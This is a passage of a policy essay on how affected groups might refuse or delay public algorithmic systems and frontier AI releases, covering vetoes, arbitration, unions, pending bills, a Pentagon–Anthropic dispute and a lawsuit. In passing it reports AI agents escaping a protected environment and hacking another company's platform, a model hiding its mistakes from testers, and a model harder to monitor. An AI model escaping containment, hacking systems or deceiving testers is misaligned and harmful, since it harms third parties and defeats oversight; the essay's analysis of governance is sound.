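One way to choose between such groups is the all-subjected principle, which gives people a say over decisions that an authority can force on them. Warren considers it too narrow as a general theory of democracy, since companies can harm people without coercing them. The principle is more useful for deciding who should hold a veto. A welfare claimant has to accept the city's scoring system or give up the benefits, whereas a taxpayer who expects the system to save money can argue for it before the city council.

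The principle gives neither side a special claim over Oakland's cameras, because they record every car that passes. Most of the city is subjected to them, including victims of crime, so an elected council is probably the right body to decide. A veto suits a distinct group that carries most of the burden.

### What delay costs

Any right to refuse takes time to exercise, and people who would benefit from a system have to wait. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how often it exposes a bad system. Suppose a system costs 1 million to buy and 300,000 to remove, and brings benefits of 300,000 a year if it is sound. Waiting six months for a sound system loses 150,000 in benefits. Catching a fault that would force the buyer to remove the system at once saves 1.3 million. The wait is therefore worthwhile if it catches such a fault in more than about one purchase in ten, before counting any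 harm to the people affected.

The chance of such a fault is probably far lower for a scheduling tool, so a veto over every purchase would waste time. It may well be higher for a system that decides who gets benefits. If delay would lead to deaths, as it might with software that detects cancer, a small pilot is better than a long wait.

### Between consultation and a veto

Several designs give a refusal some force without making it final. A suspensive veto only delays a decision. Britain's House of Lords, for example, can hold up most bills for about a year but can't stop them. Washington State comes close to this with a directive that, since September 2025, has required state agencies to give unions six months' notice of generative AI that will significantly change pay, hours or working conditions. Unions can then demand to bargain. The six months apply whether or not anyone objects, whereas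 a suspensive veto would delay only contested tools.

Another design lets the decision-maker override a refusal by publishing its reasons. The proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have made companies record which stakeholder recommendations they rejected and why, according to Kaminski and Malgieri. Having to give reasons is a weak constraint unless a court or regulator can reject bad ones. Requiring a supermajority to override a refusal, such as two-thirds of a council, is a stronger constraint, but how much stronger depends on how divided the council is. It probably wouldn't have helped Oakland's privacy commission.

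Arbitration gives the dispute to a neutral outsider, much as Germany's conciliation boards do. It is good at finding terms both sides can accept, but an unelected person may decide public policy. A public body could reduce that problem by letting the arbitrator set conditions on a system while the council kept the final vote on whether to buy it.

Consent can also expire. If claimants had to approve a system again every two years, they could base their decision on their experience of using it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that the public needs a way to raise problems collectively after a system is in use, and claimants could use these reports to judge the system. The buyer may depend on the system by then, as New York's schools did on Oracle, so consent should expire while there is still time to find another supplier.

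### One purchase under three rules

Suppose a public hospital wants software to predict which patients will miss their appointments, so that it can double-book their slots. The hospital expects to treat 2,000 more patients a year this way. When both patients turn up, both have to wait. The software would mostly pick patients who work shifts or rely on poor public transport, because they miss more appointments.

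A panel of 15 patients, drawn at random from people who have missed an appointment, rejects the plan by 11 votes to 4. The panel wants the hospital to use the predictions to offer reminders and transport. The hospital's nine board members still favour the original plan by 5 to 4.

Under a suspensive veto, the hospital waits six months. The panel can campaign during that time, and the hospital might test reminders. If the five board members don't change their minds, the hospital then buys the software as planned.

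Under a two-thirds override, the board needs six votes and has five, so the purchase fails. Managers would probably propose a milder plan to win the sixth vote, but until they do, the hospital treats no extra patients.

Under arbitration, a ruling takes three months. Suppose it lets the hospital buy the software but allows a double booking only if the patient hasn't answered a reminder. If that cuts the gain by a quarter, the hospital treats 1,500 extra patients a year.

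| Rule | Extra patients in year one | Extra patients in year two | Protection for patients likely to miss appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspensive veto | 1,000 | 2,000 | None, unless the delay changes minds |
| Two-thirds override | 0 | 0, unless the plan changes | Full |
| Arbitration | 1,125 | 1,500 | Partial |

Arbitration does better than the suspensive veto in the first year even for the hospital, because it is faster. But the ranking depends on how the board votes. If the board had favoured the plan by 7 to 2, it could have overridden the panel at once. The hospital would then have treated all 2,000 extra patients in the first year, and the panel would have had less influence than under the suspensive veto.

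### Which objections could evidence settle?

Evidence could help settle the objections about delay, cost and the quality of decisions, but there is little of it. Even good evidence can't settle who should count as affected, or whether a majority may impose a harm on a minority.

Both sides in Washington argued about delay and cost, but the legislature's summary of their testimony contains no figures. Supporters said the bill would add no cost, but the House appropriations committee added a clause that would have voided the bill unless the state budget funded it, which suggests that its members expected some cost. The European studies of employee representatives and technology don't measure how long approval takes. San Francisco's backlog of surveillance tools also provides little evidence of how delay harms the public, because departments kept using the tools while they waited.

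The best evidence on the quality of decisions comes from single cases such as Smart Check, which are easy to remember because the objectors turned out to be at least partly right. If a group blocks a good system, there is usually no later test to show that the group was wrong.

Washington's six-month notice requirement could produce better evidence. Researchers could compare projects that needed notice with similar ones just below the threshold, and record how long they took to launch, how often agencies changed or dropped them, and how many complaints followed.

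## Could such powers extend to the release of frontier AI models?

None of the powers described so far would let an affected group stop the release of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. They apply to a particular buyer, workplace or building, and a developer can release a model without the consent of anyone there. A law requiring government approval before release could change this if it gave affected groups a formal part in the procedure. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would require approval, but as sponsors and reporters describe them, the bills give affected groups no part in it.

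### One release, countless uses

When Amsterdam considered Smart Check, it was deciding on one system for one purpose, and it could name the people affected. A frontier developer makes a single decision about a model that other people will use to write software, summarise medical notes, rank job applicants and much else. Nobody can list all the uses on the day of release, or everyone they will affect. A hospital can refuse to buy the model, but the developer can still sell it to everyone else, and the hospital may get it anyway through an update to software it already owns. A criminal could also use the model to steal the records of someone who has never dealt with the developer.

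Release also happens in stages. A developer usually uses a model internally first, may then offer it to selected customers, and later sells access to the public. Some developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. A developer can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't take back published weights, so a refusal matters most before the weights are public. A rule that applied only to public release would not cover the developer's internal use of the model.

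A developer has already paid for training by the time it decides whether to release a model. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and would then bring in $5 billion. Before training, a developer that counted harm to other people in full should cancel the model if it expected more than $3 billion of harm. After training, it should cancel the release only if it expected more than $5 billion. An objection is therefore easiest to accept before training, but at that point even the developer doesn't know exactly what the model will be able to do.

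### The participatory ceiling

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) examined how far outsiders can shape a general-purpose model that others adapt for their own uses. They collected examples from developers' websites and research papers and rated them on the scale that Delgado and colleagues had used for 80 smaller AI projects. In the best-known method, contract workers compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. In other projects, members of the public vote on principles for the model, or specialists look for dangerous behaviour before release.

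Most of these efforts were consultations that helped the developer adjust a model but gave participants little influence over whether to build it or how to deploy it. Suresh and colleagues call this limit the participatory ceiling and give two causes for it. First, a few companies control the models and have little incentive to share that control. Second, the models are meant to work everywhere, while participation works best when people discuss something they know. A high-school teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in a particular classroom, but would find it harder to say whether a chatbot should prioritize respect or clear intentions.

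They propose moving participation closer to where AI is used by adding a middle layer for each field, such as healthcare, between the general model and the finished product. Nonprofits, unions or local governments would own this layer. Patient organisations could pool recordings of different dialects, use them to improve a shared transcription model, and set rules for its use. Patients and staff at each clinic could then decide whether to use it. In journalism, a union such as the NewsGuild could license its members' work collectively, which would put pressure on the companies that train the models.

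The evidence from purchases supports the local refusal part of this plan, since a council or works council can stop a particular use, but it doesn't show that such groups could block a model's release. Suresh and colleagues want developers to stay open to demands from the other layers but don't identify any power that would make them listen. The journalism example is the exception, because a union that controls data has something a developer wants. But Te Hiku Media had the same kind of control over its Māori recordings, and that didn't stop OpenAI from training on Māori speech from elsewhere.

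A law could change the incentives that help cause the ceiling. The other cause, the problem of generality, is harder to address, but it applies more to writing rules for a model's every answer than to deciding whether the model is ready. A randomly chosen teacher could reasonably judge whether to release a model that had hidden its mistakes from testers in one test out of 50. Aviv Ovadya and colleagues have since proposed a scale of "democracy levels", which measures how much authority over a decision an AI developer has handed to a representative public process. They assume that a developer can share even its central decisions, although their scale can't oblige one to do so.

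### What each existing lever can do

The six questions for testing a binding say give these answers for the five levers that people already have or that developers already offer:

| | Developers' own staff | Customers' unions and works councils | Government buyers | Residents near data centres | Developers' public input exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power? | Staff, if they organise | The customer's employees | The agency | Usually the city or county | The developer |
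| What triggers it? | A change in working conditions | Use of the model at that workplace | A contract or its renewal | A request for zoning, water or tax relief | The developer's wish to ask |
| What happens after a no? | The developer can release the model | At most, that employer can't use it as planned | The agency doesn't buy | The developer waits, adapts or builds elsewhere | The developer decides |
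| Who can override it? | Nobody needs to | An arbitrator, a court or a conciliation board | Courts | Often the state | Nobody needs to |
| Who pays for experts? | Staff are the experts | The employer, in Germany | The agency | Sometimes the developer | The developer |
| What remedy follows a breach? | A grievance, if a contract covers it | An injunction or arbitration | Ending the contract | A court order, under some agreements | None |

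No column contains a refusal that would stop a model's release. Disputes over data centres, such as Tucson's, come closest to affecting a whole company because they can slow its supply of computing power, but building permits aren't tied to particular models.

### Developers' own staff

Under American labour law, a developer would probably have to bargain with a union over the effects of a release but not the release itself, because product design is management's choice. No leading developer is known to have a union contract that covers releases.

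Staff can have great leverage without a union, because AI developers find them hard to replace. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. But they were defending a chief executive, and many owned shares that would gain value if the company grew. Employees who profit from a release can't be relied on to represent the people it may harm.

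In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately pace automated AI development. Chief executives and co-founders also signed, so the statement was closer to an industry petition than a staff demand. It bound no company, though it helped inspire a bill that would track AI systems' ability to do AI research.

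*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that in early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor than its predecessors, although some employees were "deeply concerned". A month later the company dismissed three employees. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that one of them believed the reason was that they had put safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests, though this is only one side's account. American law protects joint complaints about working conditions more clearly than complaints about danger to the public, so staff who object to a release take a real risk.

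A union could reduce that risk. It could also ask the company to write its published safety framework into the contract, so that an arbitrator could decide whether a release had violated the framework. Politico's journalists got two AI products shut down largely because their contract set a standard of human oversight. A developer could refuse to discuss such a clause, and the union probably couldn't lawfully strike to get it.

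### Customers' unions and works councils

A German works council can keep a new model out of its own company, at least until a conciliation board rules. If the company has 10,000 employees and would have paid $30 a month for each, the developer loses $3.6 million a year, which is less than 0.01 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $40 billion annually.

Unions that negotiate for a whole industry have more leverage. Hollywood's studios bargain together, so a condition on AI in their contract applies to every major buyer. Unions elsewhere could use industry-wide talks to insist that employers buy only from developers who publish certain test results. A developer might find it easier to publish them than to lose the industry's business, which would also help people outside the union.

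However, developers regularly retire old models on their own schedule, so a customer whose works council approved one model may have to move to its successor. If the successor can monitor staff in new ways, the employer needs another agreement, but the developer has no reason to wait for it before retiring the old model.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments are the buyers most likely to influence a frontier developer, and in 2026 the US Defense Department tried to get Anthropic to accept fewer limits on its model, Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's opinion closely, explains that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

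In January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on February 26. The following week Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. One of the department's reasons was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. An official wrote that this raised the question of whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

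On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that a supplier can be a supply chain risk under a 2018 law if it can manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. The majority found that Anthropic met this test because it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a supplier's honest enforcement of restrictions the government dislikes. In August a court in California had set aside a separate label the department had put on Anthropic under a narrower law.

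Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

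The people with the most to lose, Americans whose data a surveillance system might search and people within range of an autonomous weapon, took no part in any of this. Their only protection was a term in someone else's contract, and the department could escape that term by choosing another supplier. If the ruling stands, the next supplier has less reason to insist on such a term. But the department's refusal decided only which model it and its contractors would use, and Anthropic could still release models to everyone else.

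Limits in a statute would be harder to escape, because they would bind the Defense Department whichever supplier it chose. UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI* describes a June 2026 bill, the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, which covers autonomous weapons and surveillance systems that use AI. The bill would regulate the use of AI but not the release of models.

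### When developers ask the public

Several developers have asked the public how their models should behave. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be representative, proposed and voted on principles, and the company trained a model on the result. Suresh and colleagues point out that the company kept the principles with broad support and dropped controversial ones, such as whether a model should put the individual or the collective good first. OpenAI funded projects on "democratic inputs" to AI, but many ended without clear guidance on how to use the findings.

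In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI made some changes as a result, which is more than most consultations achieve, but it chose which ones to make. None of these exercises required the developer to accept the outcome, and none covered whether it should release a model.

### When developers refuse on their own

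Developers themselves have held back models. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

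No affected group could have made these decisions, which cost the companies sales. They also show that refusing a release is practical even late in the process. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before it shelved the next version, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anyone who thought GPT-6 Astra was too risky, or that GPT-6.2 Astra came out too early, had nobody to appeal to. Anthropic likewise decides for itself when its filters are good enough.

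OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model release. When the company restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object on the condition that the committee keep this power. But the committee's members come from the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, and people outside the company have no right to ask them to halt a release.

### Bills that would require approval

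*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by December 2026. None is law, but each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test the model | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Withhold the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
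| SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Set binding safety standards and block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act, as Representative Lori Trahan revised it | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would allow the earliest intervention, because evaluators would test models before the developer used them internally. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or what goes into developing them. That would make a refusal possible before the developer had paid for training. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would start after 18 months.

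Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the president signed an order in June for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. A White House group called the Super Intelligence Force has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. This informal check is even harder for outsiders to approach than a formal one would be.

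### Affected groups in the approval process

Neither Hashim and colleagues' comparison nor the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act mentions a right for affected people to see the test results, ask for a hearing or appeal against an approval. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), quotes Representative Don Beyer as seeking input on the text from "experts and safety leaders". Under ordinary administrative law, groups could probably comment on the regulator's general standards, but this would only be consultation and would not concern any particular model.

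The SAFE AI Act would benefit affected people after a release by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A developer that expected to pay damages might also release more carefully. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a different proposal, but it regards liability for severe harm as the part that would give a developer's other duties consequences. It also considers liability the hardest part to turn into a workable standard.

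Many of the harms that affected groups complain about would also fall outside an approval test for catastrophic risk. The July 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Trahan has since revised, defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident also had to be of a listed kind, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons. Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of benefits fraud. A similar failure by a frontier model would not have qualified, even if each person had lost $30,000 (just over $1 billion in total). Blocking a release is a drastic power, and there are good reasons to reserve it for catastrophic risks, but workers and claimants would then still need a say over each purchase.

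Nuclear licensing offers one example of how to decide who has standing. The US Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to grant a hearing on a reactor licence to anyone whose interest the decision may affect. The commission generally presumes that people who live within 50 miles qualify, but they must also raise a specific objection and give some support for it. AI has no comparable geographic test, so a regulator could instead admit organisations that represent people in a particular field, such as nurses, bank customers or benefit claimants. This would give Suresh and colleagues' middle layer a role in the release itself.

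Such a right could stop a project after most of the money has been spent. On Long island, New York, the utility LILCO built the Shoreham nuclear plant at a cost of about $6 billion. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that the area could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in emergency planning, which the federal regulator required. LILCO eventually agreed with the state to close the finished plant before it had operated commercially. Opponents can fairly cite Shoreham as a successful local refusal, and the industry can cite it as a reason to ask people before building. An AI developer that learned of an objection only after training a model would similarly risk losing what it had spent.

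### A lawsuit against five companies

Without a place in any approval procedure, some groups have gone to court. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems, which is close to California's legal definition of a nuisance.

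The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites recent incidents and AI companies' own warnings. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, got out of a protected environment and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI noticed only days later. The warnings include Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". The incidents are probably stronger evidence, since a court can more easily find that a company broke the law by letting its agents hack someone than by expecting a disaster.

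Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. If so, victims could not count on being compensated afterwards, which is an argument for a court order now. It also suggests that liability, even under the SAFE AI Act, can't replace giving affected groups a say before release.

To sue under this law, an organisation has to show that it lost money or property itself. The plaintiffs say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the harms. In 2023 California's highest court accepted that an organisation can sue if it spends money, apart from legal costs, responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *California Medical Association v. Aetna Healthcare of California Inc*. The chamber had wanted only those who do business with the defendant to be able to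 sue, which would have excluded most affected people.

The rule lets advocacy groups sue based on what they spend, not whom they represent. Someone whose data an AI agent stole could not sue under it without having lost money or property, but a nonprofit that wrote a guide to such thefts perhaps could. The four groups also don't have to consult anyone before settling. Stopping all development at five companies would be an extraordinary step for a state judge, but even a narrow order, such as a ban on releasing agents that fail a particular test, would bind the companies.

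The Progressive Policy Institute (2025) argues against letting private parties enforce AI rules at all. It says that lawyers who can earn money from such suits tend to bring expensive cases over technical violations that harmed nobody. That is a fair concern about laws that pay a fixed sum for each violation, but it has less force here because the plaintiffs want a court order, not money.

### Federal preemption

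States could create rights that Congress leaves out, unless Congress stops them. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte published in June 2026, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that state laws on companion chatbots and laws of "general applicability" would have survived, but three state laws on frontier developers might not have. California's unfair competition law probably counts as one of these general laws, so the nonprofits could still have brought their suit.

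Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft was the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but judged that its preemption of state law made it harmful overall. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By December, however, none of the three main bills would preempt stronger state laws, Hashim and colleagues note, and Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

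The case for one national rule is that a developer can't easily release a different model in each state, so one strict state could in practice set the rule for everyone, including people who never voted there. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, an announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters praised the act's uniform standards as an alternative to a patchwork of 50 states. The Supreme Court has accepted a similar effect from a state food law. In 2023 it upheld a California law, passed by the state's voters, that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states.

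California could perhaps require a developer to satisfy a panel of residents before selling a model in the state. Its current law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it doesn't let the state block a release. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in carrying out the law to influence AI governance around the world. An important choice for affected groups is how much of what developers report the state makes public.

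Companies also help to write these rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it legally harder than it is today to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Affected groups can lobby too, but few can draft a federal bill and get it to lawmakers.

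### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly, drawn at random from the whole population, suits frontier AI better than a claimants' panel or a works council, because nearly everyone is affected and no single group can speak for the rest. In 2024 the Belgian government convened 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI policy, but their conclusions were only advisory.

Assemblies have had the most effect when another body could turn their advice into a binding decision. In Ireland, 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, parliament called a referendum, and in 2018 voters agreed by about two to one. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter". He then rejected some, and the government weakened others. The convention had no legal power to make him keep his promise.

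An assembly on frontier AI would need that power written into law. Under one possible law, the assembly would decide once a year the standards a model must meet before release, such as how often it may disobey instructions in tests. The regulator would have to refuse any model that fell short. Congress could keep the power to override the assembly by a vote. Assembly members would need their own budget for experts.

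In the United States such a law would face a constitutional problem. People who exercise significant federal authority generally have to be appointed by the president, a court or the head of a department. Congress might get around this by having the commerce secretary appoint whoever the draw selected, but nobody has tried it. The assembly would also leave out the rest of the world. A global assembly is possible in principle. In 2021, 100 people from many countries met online to discuss climate change, but no government was bound to follow their conclusions.

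### Secrecy, speed and competition

Developers can object that showing test results to outsiders could reveal trade secrets, and that a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but weaker reasons to exclude affected groups altogether, because members of German works councils already see confidential information and must keep it secret. An assembly could rely on a few experts with security clearance to review the results, and learn only whether a model had passed.

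Secrecy also has drawbacks. Irwin cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's managers knew for weeks before the public did that the company's agents had hijacked a German website. An affected group with a right to incident reports could have raised this while OpenAI was preparing to release its next model, a time when a developer will rarely volunteer such information.

Speed is a bigger difficulty. Ireland's assembly spent five weekends over about five months on abortion, while OpenAI alone made three release decisions between September and November 2026. No assembly could vote on each decision, and a hearing on each would be hard to fit in. This is the main reason to give affected groups power over the standard, which changes slowly, and leave officials to apply it to each model.

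The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a release gate can bind developers only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to assess every model. It counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. With so few companies, a well-funded agency could plausibly assess all their models. If the agency were overstretched, a modest standard that it enforced would protect people better than a strict one that it applied carelessly.

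The argument from international competition is that if one country refuses a release, the risk remains and another country gains the advantage. President Trump has favoured rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China. If a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a similar model a few months later, Americans will face many of the same dangers whatever their regulator decided. A national veto therefore delays the risks that any comparable model would create, but only for a limited time.

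But it can do more about risks that come from a particular company's model, such as agents that break into other people's systems, because blocking that model removes that source of harm. The objection applies equally to approval by officials and to pauses that developers choose themselves, so it is no reason to prefer those to a say for affected groups. The employees who signed Pacing the Frontier asked for an international effort because they saw the same problem. Their request would not give the public a part in that effort, and negotiators could include one most easily at the start, before governments had agreed on who decides.
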